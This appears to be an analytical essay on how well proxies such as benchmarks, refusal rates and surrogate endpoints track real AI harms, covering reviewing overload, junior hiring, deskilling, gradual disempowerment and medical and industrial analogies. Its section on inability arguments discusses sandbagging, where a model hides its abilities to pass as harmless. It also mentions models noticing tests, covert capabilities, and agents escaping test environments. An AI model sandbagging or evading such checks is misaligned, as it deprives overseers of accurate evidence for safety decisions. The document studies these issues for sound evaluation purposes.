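A paper written with AI may be correct, original and useful to its author, and still take reviewers' time away from other submissions. AI has made papers faster to write, but somebody still has to check them. If submissions double and a committee's reviewing time stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention on average.

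STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, seems to be facing this problem. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. The public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665 in November 2026, although new rules limited each author to five. If every submission needs three reviews, the committee now needs about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. Explaining the rules, the programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video of an author explaining the work.

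The figures show a heavier load, but not how much of it AI caused or whether reviewing got worse. Some of the extra papers may contain good results that AI helped find. The new rules also make the list of papers and authors public, which changes what it means to submit. To measure the harm, the organisers would have to compare how many errors reviewers missed, or how many good papers they rejected, before and after the rise.

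In its 2027 submission policies, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, attributes much of the recent rise in submissions across machine learning conferences to papers on which no author is qualified to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Such papers add reviewing work without adding reviewers, so ICLR now allows each author at most one such paper.

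Open-source software has had similar trouble. The curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, complained that AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws were using up his small team's time. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, so honest researchers lost their reward too.

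Hiring could show a similar effect. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, when firms chose at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as one who sent a single application. When every firm used the same model, the applicant was only about twice as likely. If employers judge independently, each extra application is another chance, so people with AI tools have good reason to send many more. A shared model would reduce that incentive, but it would also increase the chance that every employer rejects some applicants.

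Reviewers and employers can use AI to keep up, and STOC allows this. But correlated errors may then affect the checking too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A reviewer who relies on AI could therefore miss mistakes that an author's AI made. The same problem affects benchmarks that use a model as the scorer.

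### What varied models and prompts could change

The evidence for these effects differs in kind:

| Effect | Evidence from real use | Evidence from experiments and simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes that shut people out | No count of real applicants | Models often share wrong answers, and simulated firms exclude the same people |
| More uniform writing | Scientists have adopted some of the same words, but their vocabulary is as varied as before | Stories written with AI ideas are more alike, and models often repeat ideas |
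| Narrower science | Papers that use AI cover less ground, but most whole fields show no narrowing since 2022 | AI agents propose less varied ideas than people publish |
| Overloaded reviewing | Submissions have risen sharply, and institutions have changed their rules | Little so far |

Using different models helps most when everyone would otherwise use the same one, as in the simulation in which exclusion fell from 75% to 20%. It helps less when people expect the models to correct one another. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

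Variety can also reduce accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' job market, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a leading company, even though those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did. An employer that chose a weaker model for variety would make worse hires itself, while most of the benefit would go to applicants whom other employers had rejected. Few employers are likely to do this without an outside incentive.

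Changing the prompt can make models' writing more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and tried five new wordings, such as telling the model to be a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. With the strongest wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more of the answers were hard to classify. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good. A company could add such wording to prompts automatically, so users wouldn't have to.

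Research ideas were harder to diversify. Tang and Yang tried five language models and five ways of organising the agents. On their measure of spread, human papers scored 0.599 and the AI ideas 0.554. Ideas from two different models were only slightly farther apart, at 0.570. The best-known model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

Using different models would not help an overloaded committee, which has the same number of papers to read whichever model wrote them. Limits on submissions, a duty to review and an end to cash rewards address the cause more directly, though they can also keep out good work.

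Finding shared mistakes needn't be expensive, because leaderboards already record many models' answers to the same questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboard operators publish how often the models fail together. Lawmakers could require something similar. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but an audit of one tool can't reveal that several employers are using it to turn away the same people.

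## Slow effects on work, skills and institutions

When several employers adopt the same model, its mistakes can immediately shut people out of jobs. Other effects take months or years to appear. A doctor who always works with an AI system may slowly get worse at working without it, and a firm that stops hiring trainees may not run short of experienced staff until its current employees retire.

Tests before release can't detect slow effects because they end before the effects are large enough to measure. If regular use of AI reduced people's skill at a task by 1% each month, the loss after a one-week trial would be about 0.25%, too small to separate from the ordinary differences between people. After three years the loss would be about 30%, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, and many users would have switched to another company's model.

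### Why slow effects are hard to attribute

The longer an effect takes, the more other things change in the meantime. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after US interest rates began to rise and while employers were still adjusting to the pandemic and to remote work. Nobody can rerun those years without AI, so researchers compare groups that AI affects to different degrees:

estimated effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

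Comparing changes in hiring between more and less exposed occupations gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed equally without AI. It also misses any effect AI had on both groups. If AI cut hiring by 3 percentage points in every occupation and by another 5 in the most exposed ones, the estimate would be 5 points, although the exposed occupations had lost 8. As more people use AI, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that AI hasn't affected.

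Tracing an effect to one model is even harder. A firm's staff may use chatbots from three companies, and its managers may cut trainee posts because of what they expect next year's models to do. Even a sound estimate of AI's effect on hiring would therefore not show how much any one developer's product contributed.

Bengio and colleagues write that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

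### Young workers in exposed occupations

Junior hiring may already have begun to fall, a change that refusal tests and compute thresholds would miss. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a US payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to particular firms. Employment of experienced workers had stayed stable.

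In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June 2026. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups using ratings, made with GPT-4, of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one level by the other shows how far the exposed occupations have fallen behind:

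shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little.

The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, with different adjustments for other causes.

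| Adjustment | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education may explain at least half. After adjusting for all three, neither estimate is statistically significant. Adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. But if the pandemic damaged graduates' education, leaving out that adjustment wrongly attributes some of the pandemic's effect to AI.

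Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, then fell back to about its earlier level by November 2022. The decline continued for another three and a half years, including a period when interest rates were falling, so it was more than a simple return to normal.

Two further patterns suggest that AI contributed to the losses. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and are absent where people mainly use it to support their own work. They are also largest in the states where people use Claude most. But both patterns rely on one company's usage data, and ADP's records are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the firms that cut hiring were the ones that had adopted AI. They used exposure to AI as a proxy for adoption, much as safety tests use refusal rates as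 a proxy for harm.

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, with a plausible range that included zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. They disagreed most about education, health and public administration, and changes in how the government weighted its survey may explain part of that disagreement.

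Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warnings, not as estimates of what AI caused. There is strong evidence that these firms have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but only moderate evidence at best that AI is the main reason. None of the data concerns a particular model.

These percentages leave the harm to young people uncertain. Growth in other occupations offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. The records also don't show what happened to the people these firms didn't hire, who may have found similar jobs at start-ups outside the sample or spent a year unemployed.

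### Studies that found no clear disruption

Other researchers have looked for wider damage to employment and not found it. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel et al., 2025), from Yale University's Budget Lab, found no discernible disruption in the mix of US occupations since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found that chatbots' average effects on pay and working hours were close to zero.

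These results are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Total employment in its sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. If their employment fell by 10% and nobody else's changed, total employment would fall by less than 1%, which other changes in the economy could easily hide.

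The newest studies do not settle the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, that found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records and found that interest rates played only a limited role. They also cite Lambert and Schindler, whose data from online professional profiles and job advertisements suggest that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared. The 19% and the stable total could be quoted to support opposite conclusions, but neither figure establishes whether AI has cost young people their jobs.

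### More code, few extra releases

Measures of AI use at work can also greatly overstate its effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied programmers and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A forecast that assumed releases would grow in line with coding activity could have been six times too high. Making software also requires people to decide what to build, check that the code works and fit it into the rest of the product. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly leaves more code waiting for them.

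Releases are a proxy too, since one release may contain many improvements or a single corrected typo. Downloads better reflect what users gain, but they depend on how much attention people have for new software. The results are still a reason not to predict job losses from activity alone. An employer whose programmers write nearly three times as much code doesn't necessarily need a third as many programmers.

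The same gap can hide a harm. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms can build up "capability debt" by keeping output steady while cutting the training, reviewing and mentoring that reliable work depends on. Output would fall only years later, when experienced staff left and nobody could replace them. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it, though the fall in junior hiring is the first sign one would expect if it were right.

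### Doctors who lose practice

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skill comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctors still performed some examinations without it.

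Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A test of the AI system would have missed this, because such tests measure how many adenomas doctors find with the system switched on. A system could score well while making doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. This loss of skill would matter if the software failed or if a doctor moved to a clinic that didn't have it.

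But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the clinics. The data include 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI in that period was only about 25%, lower than the earlier rate without AI. Since trials have generally found that such systems help doctors detect more, this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

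All 19 doctors were highly experienced, so the results may not apply to trainees, who could fail to learn the skill in the first place. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors might have recovered quickly with practice, or their performance might have continued to fall. Nobody has counted the cancers that patients developed because the doctors' performance fell. The study is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but it is weak evidence of a general loss of medical skill.

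### What the education studies can show

Schools have the same problem on a larger scale, because a pupil can hand in better work while learning less. A Stanford University review, which *Education Week* covered in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), examined 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 (about 3%) that could test cause and effect.

AI's effect on learning is usually hard to measure because pupils choose how much to use it. The research on loneliness and heavy ChatGPT use has the same problem. Keen pupils may use AI to practise more, and struggling pupils may use it because they are behind. A study also needs an exam that pupils take without AI.

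In the 52 stronger studies, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A single figure for "AI use in schools" is therefore hard to interpret, because two classes could spend the same number of hours with the same chatbot and learn very different amounts.

A few studies provide reasonable evidence that how pupils use AI matters. Evidence about a whole generation's ability to write or reason is much weaker. Pupils who have had capable chatbots throughout their schooling are still at school, and their exam results will also reflect the pandemic, changes in teaching and other influences.

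### How people could gradually lose influence

Jobs and skills also give people influence over the institutions that govern them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose that influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers.
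2. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative in almost every role, including making decisions, producing art and providing companionship.
3. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who hold back lose ground to their competitors.
4. Each replacement makes people slightly less necessary, which weakens their bargaining power. Workers gain little by striking if their employer can manage without them, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to fear unhappy voters.
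5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-written media can make the change seem natural.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if they still vote and hold the same formal rights.

Every AI system involved could pass every refusal test, because the loss comes from many replacements added together, each of which may be harmless or even helpful. If a tax office uses AI to answer letters faster, citizens benefit, but no test of that system would show how much less the government needs its staff. Sharma and colleagues, who looked for signs of lost judgement in conversations with Claude, expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI alone.

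The argument's first step has some historical support. Governments that depend on oil revenue have often been less responsive to their citizens than those that depend on income tax, though researchers disagree about how much of the difference oil revenue explains. The later steps are predictions. Weaker hiring of young people would be consistent with the start of such a process, but also with an ordinary slump in graduate jobs.

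Permanent disempowerment is also hard to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as the loss of meaningful influence and, permanently, of any realistic way to restore it. The paper scores influence from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the score depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The score could also stay the same while power moved from many people to a few.

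By the standards that Wallach and colleagues set for safety benchmarks, gradual disempowerment is still a background concept, with no agreed definition or tested instrument. Labour's share of national income is an imperfect indicator, because it could fall while people kept their influence through votes and savings. The second half of the definition, that the loss is permanent, is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe permanence while the loss is happening. Gradual disempowerment is therefore measured far less well than refusal rates, though critics often cite it to point out the weaknesses of those rates.

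### Objections to the argument

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned the machines, though there might be very few of them. Governments could also tax AI's earnings and share out the money. He also argues that even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, people with money still choose what to pay for.

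Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they wanted. They would have strong reasons to stop the process, and only a small number of people would need to agree to do so. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The distinction matters for measurement because someone worried about concentrated power would track who owns and controls AI, while someone worried about everyone losing power would track how much any person can still change.

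Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can still earn a wage, but they would lose that fallback if nobody needed their labour. People can also hold formal power without real control. The British government, for example, collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it spends them. Defenders also argue that culture shapes what people want, so consumers' choices may not protect them from AI systems that supply most of their culture.

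The British example supports the critics in one respect, because kings did not lose their power smoothly or unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war and executed one king, and a later one fled the country. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the gradual scenarios describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse, but leave out strikes, new laws, political movements and other feedback that could slow or reverse it.

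People also react to what they expect AI to do. Even a sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could lead to restrictions on AI long before any unemployment appeared. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval driven by such expectations, and argues that the most serious disruption may come from people's reaction to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. No test of a model could predict this upheaval, since it would depend on what people believed about AI.

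Some institutions have already resisted in small ways. The curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws when AI-written ones became a burden, and the STOC conference limited submissions. Both could see the burden and had the authority to change their own rules. A worker who wants an employer to keep hiring trainees can't see a comparable burden and has no authority over hiring.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better, but this is true only if somebody is measuring it. The payroll study could find the divergence because ADP had detailed monthly records from before ChatGPT onward, and the Polish clinics could compare detection rates because they had recorded them before introducing AI. Researchers who start collecting data after an effect becomes obvious will have no baseline to compare it with.

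### How quickly organisations change

How soon these effects arrive depends on more than the models' capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI could transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly this happens. For example, before a hospital can benefit from a better model, it may have to buy software, retrain staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

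In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI use in safety-critical areas lags decades behind what the technology can do. One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that its inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes "predicted" sepsis that the doctor had already begun to treat.

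If Kapoor and colleagues are right, forecasts based on capability scores will tend to place societal effects too early. The evidence on work fits this view so far. Models have improved enormously since 2022, but total employment in the payroll data has kept growing, and the jump in coding activity has led to a much smaller rise in software releases.

Individuals, however, have taken up AI quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Some slow effects need only individual use. A pupil can use a chatbot to write essays without any change at the school, and this may start to affect the pupil's writing years before the school has a policy.

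Slow change in organisations can still have a large effect eventually. If firms take 15 years to rebuild their work around AI, junior jobs could disappear over that period, which would span dozens of generations of models. Governments would have more time to respond, but researchers would find it even harder to separate AI's effect from that of other changes.

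## When a proxy is good enough to act on

For harms that are severe or impossible to undo, a government usually has to choose between acting on a proxy and not acting at all. It can't wait for the clearest evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons, because that evidence would be an epidemic. It can wait for better evidence of what AI has done to junior hiring, which economists may need another decade to settle, if it can still help the people affected by then.

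### Acting before the harm

Bengio and colleagues focus their assessment on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because they think the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology most easily while it is new, when they can't yet foresee its harms. He recalled that in the early days of the car, a British royal commission saw dust from untarred roads as its most serious problem. Once a technology's harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough, so he advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse.

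His advice suggests that proxies matter most when a release can't be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't recall them, so its decision has to rest much more on evidence from before the release.

A proxy doesn't need to be very accurate if the possible loss is large enough. Acting on it makes sense when:

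chance of harm, given the proxy result × loss that action would prevent > cost of acting

Suppose a test result leaves a 2% chance that a model will contribute to a disaster costing $500 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would prevent it. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying even though 49 of every 50 such alarms would be false. But this conclusion depends on how well the proxy supports the 2% estimate. If the proxy is so poor that the true probability could be 0.002%, the expected loss could be as low as $10 million, and the safeguard would be a waste of money.

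According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't make that decision a mistake, since the developers could have relaxed the safeguards later but could not have undone an attack.

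### Ruling out danger with an easier task

Proxies are most convincing when they only have to support a conclusion in one direction. For example, a model that fails an easier version of a dangerous task probably can't do the real one, but passing the easier version doesn't show that it can.

AI safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out its usual steps:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome.
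2. The team designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans should be able to do.
3. The developer trains the model specifically to do the proxy tasks, and it still fails.

The argument assumes that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and that the model won't gain the ability while in use. It also assumes that the red team is about as good as real attackers and the model would be at finding dangerous plans.

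Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the test. Let *d* be the chance, before testing, that a model is dangerous. Let *m* be the share of dangerous models that fail the test anyway, and *h* the share of harmless models that fail it. Then:

P(dangerous, given a fail) = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × h)

The table uses invented figures and starts from a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
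|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen task | 5% | 90% | 1.4% | 70% |
| Task that has become too easy | 5% | 10% | 11% | 21% |
| Task on which dangerous models often hide their ability | 50% | 90% | 12% | 56% |

If a model fails the well-chosen task, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 1.4%. Once a task has become too easy, most models pass, and a pass barely changes that chance. A model that hides its ability will still fail the task, which falsely reassures evaluators. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats this deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as a central weakness of inability arguments.

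That paper also points out that a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants. An evaluator can instead try to show that a model lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as strategic planning or understanding what other people believe. This is cheaper, but it adds the assumption that manipulation is impossible without that skill.

### When models start to pass

Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were relying mainly on such arguments to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that models would eventually cross the thresholds, and that developers would then have to show that a model wouldn't use its dangerous abilities or that safeguards would stop it. By then, more would also depend on the argument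 being right.

METR (2026) came close to this point when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set a limit. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. But that judgement rested partly on other evidence, including the model's poor prioritisation in an open-ended research task and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

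A shortage of hard tasks is difficult to fix, because a task that would take an expert weeks also takes a long time to design, check and run. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments show how this affects a decision. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The first of the report's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Other claims concern how well Anthropic has aligned its models and how likely its safeguards are to stop them.

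Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

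This agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection shrinks with each more capable model, and the tests may not show when it is gone. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may notice tests more often, and may change suddenly as they grow.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

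METR's reviews of a different risk, automated research and development, suggest that better access can change a reviewer's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk in its February report. For the August report, METR received extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so a low risk estimate didn't mean that they were still below it.

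A safety argument is stronger when it doesn't rely on a single kind of evidence or protection. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an argument from Google DeepMind that began as an inability case and now also relies on control mechanisms. The paper lists objections to the tests of whether a model can act stealthily: the tests are less realistic than real use, a model might recognise them, and extra tools or memory might give it abilities it lacked when tested. Many of these objections would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but they weaken an argument less if it also includes safeguards to stop a capable model.

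Even a perfect inability argument rules out only harms that require the ability the model lacks. A model too weak to help build a weapon can still be used to fill a conference with unread papers, or cause five employers to reject the same person.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers have spent decades working out which proxies they can trust. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement they use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates can make trials faster and cheaper, and some have served patients well. Doctors who treat HIV, for example, rely on the amount of virus in the blood.

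The best-known failure of a proxy comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress those beats. Doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives and were already prescribing them. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patients who responded to a drug or a placebo.

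Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. The drugs improved the proxy measure but increased deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

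The biostatistician Ross Prentice published a formal standard for surrogates in 1989. It requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. In practice, researchers check that the treatment changes both the surrogate and the outcome, and that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The hardest condition, which *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) gives as Prentice's criterion, is that the treatment has no further bearing on the outcome once the surrogate is known:

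P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The CAST drugs failed this condition because, although irregular beats did predict death, the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of irregular beats didn't capture. Anthropic saw a milder version of the problem when it trained a model on dilemmas similar to those in its test. The training nearly eliminated bad behaviour on the test, but not in wider audits.

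Meeting Prentice's criterion isn't always enough. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that a treatment can still improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome, a "surrogate paradox", unless the relationship between the two always runs in the same direction. Suppose lower blood pressure helps people whose pressure is high but harms people whose pressure is already low. A drug that mostly affects the second group would improve average blood pressure but make patients worse off, even if it acted only through blood pressure.

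Researchers can get stronger evidence by comparing many trials:

effect on outcome = α + β × effect on surrogate + error

Each trial supplies one point. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, and the errors are small, researchers can predict a new treatment's benefit from its effect on the surrogate. This is a much stricter test than showing that patients with better surrogate values live longer. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the approach to AI, treating changes to a language model system as the treatments and pre-release tests as the surrogate.

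*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a surrogate that works in one study may perform differently in a population with other characteristics.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises three levels of evidence for surrogates, which *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) lists as candidate, reasonably likely and fully validated. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious illnesses on the basis of a reasonably likely surrogate. Companies must run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw a drug that fails.

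This compromise gets drugs to patients sooner, but the check can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because it seemed to reduce births before 37 weeks. A larger trial found no benefit to babies, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023.

### Injury rates at Texas City

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that BP had relied on the refinery's low personal injury rate as a sign of safety, and that this rate gave a false picture of the risk of a major accident.

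Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and burns. A company can lower them with handrails, gloves and reminders, none of which stops a corroded pipe from leaking or a tower from overfilling. The injury rate was worth measuring, but everyday injuries and explosions had largely different causes. The same vent stack had released flammable vapour several times before, and those releases were a better warning of an explosion than the injury rate.

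A second proxy failed during the accident itself. The liquid-level gauge could be useful at normal levels, but it was dangerous to trust outside them because it covered only the bottom few feet of a tower about 170 feet tall. When the operators filled the tower far beyond that range, the display showed the level slowly falling while it was still rising.

The oil industry responded with measurements closer to the accident it feared. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of measurements. The top two count leaks of dangerous material, with the worst in the first tier. The third counts near misses, such as occasions when a safety system had to activate, and the fourth tracks lapses in routine work, such as overdue inspections. Near misses happen often enough to measure, and they share causes with the disasters.

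AI developers could count near misses too. A record of how often safeguards stopped an agent from leaving its test environment would be better evidence of the risk of an escape than a count of the insults the model refused to write. But as with injury rates, a company that rewards low numbers may get fewer reports even if near misses are just as common.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw on drugs, cars and aviation to argue that safety tests must track real-world risks, improve over time and have well-funded institutions behind them. Car safety shows how what gets measured can change. Early efforts focused on drivers' mistakes, through licences and drink-driving laws. Regulators later turned to how well a car protects its occupants in a crash and, in Europe, also to how it affects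 pedestrians and cyclists.

Pharmaceutical regulators also keep measuring after a product's release. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

Good proxies are harder to find for AI than for drugs. A drug has a fixed formula, a dose and a list of approved uses, while developers design chatbots for almost any use and the same request can produce different replies. Weidinger and colleagues add that people may form relationships with these systems, and that the risks of those relationships develop over time. Researchers can also gather evidence for a heart drug surrogate over decades of trials, but an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has measured its effects.

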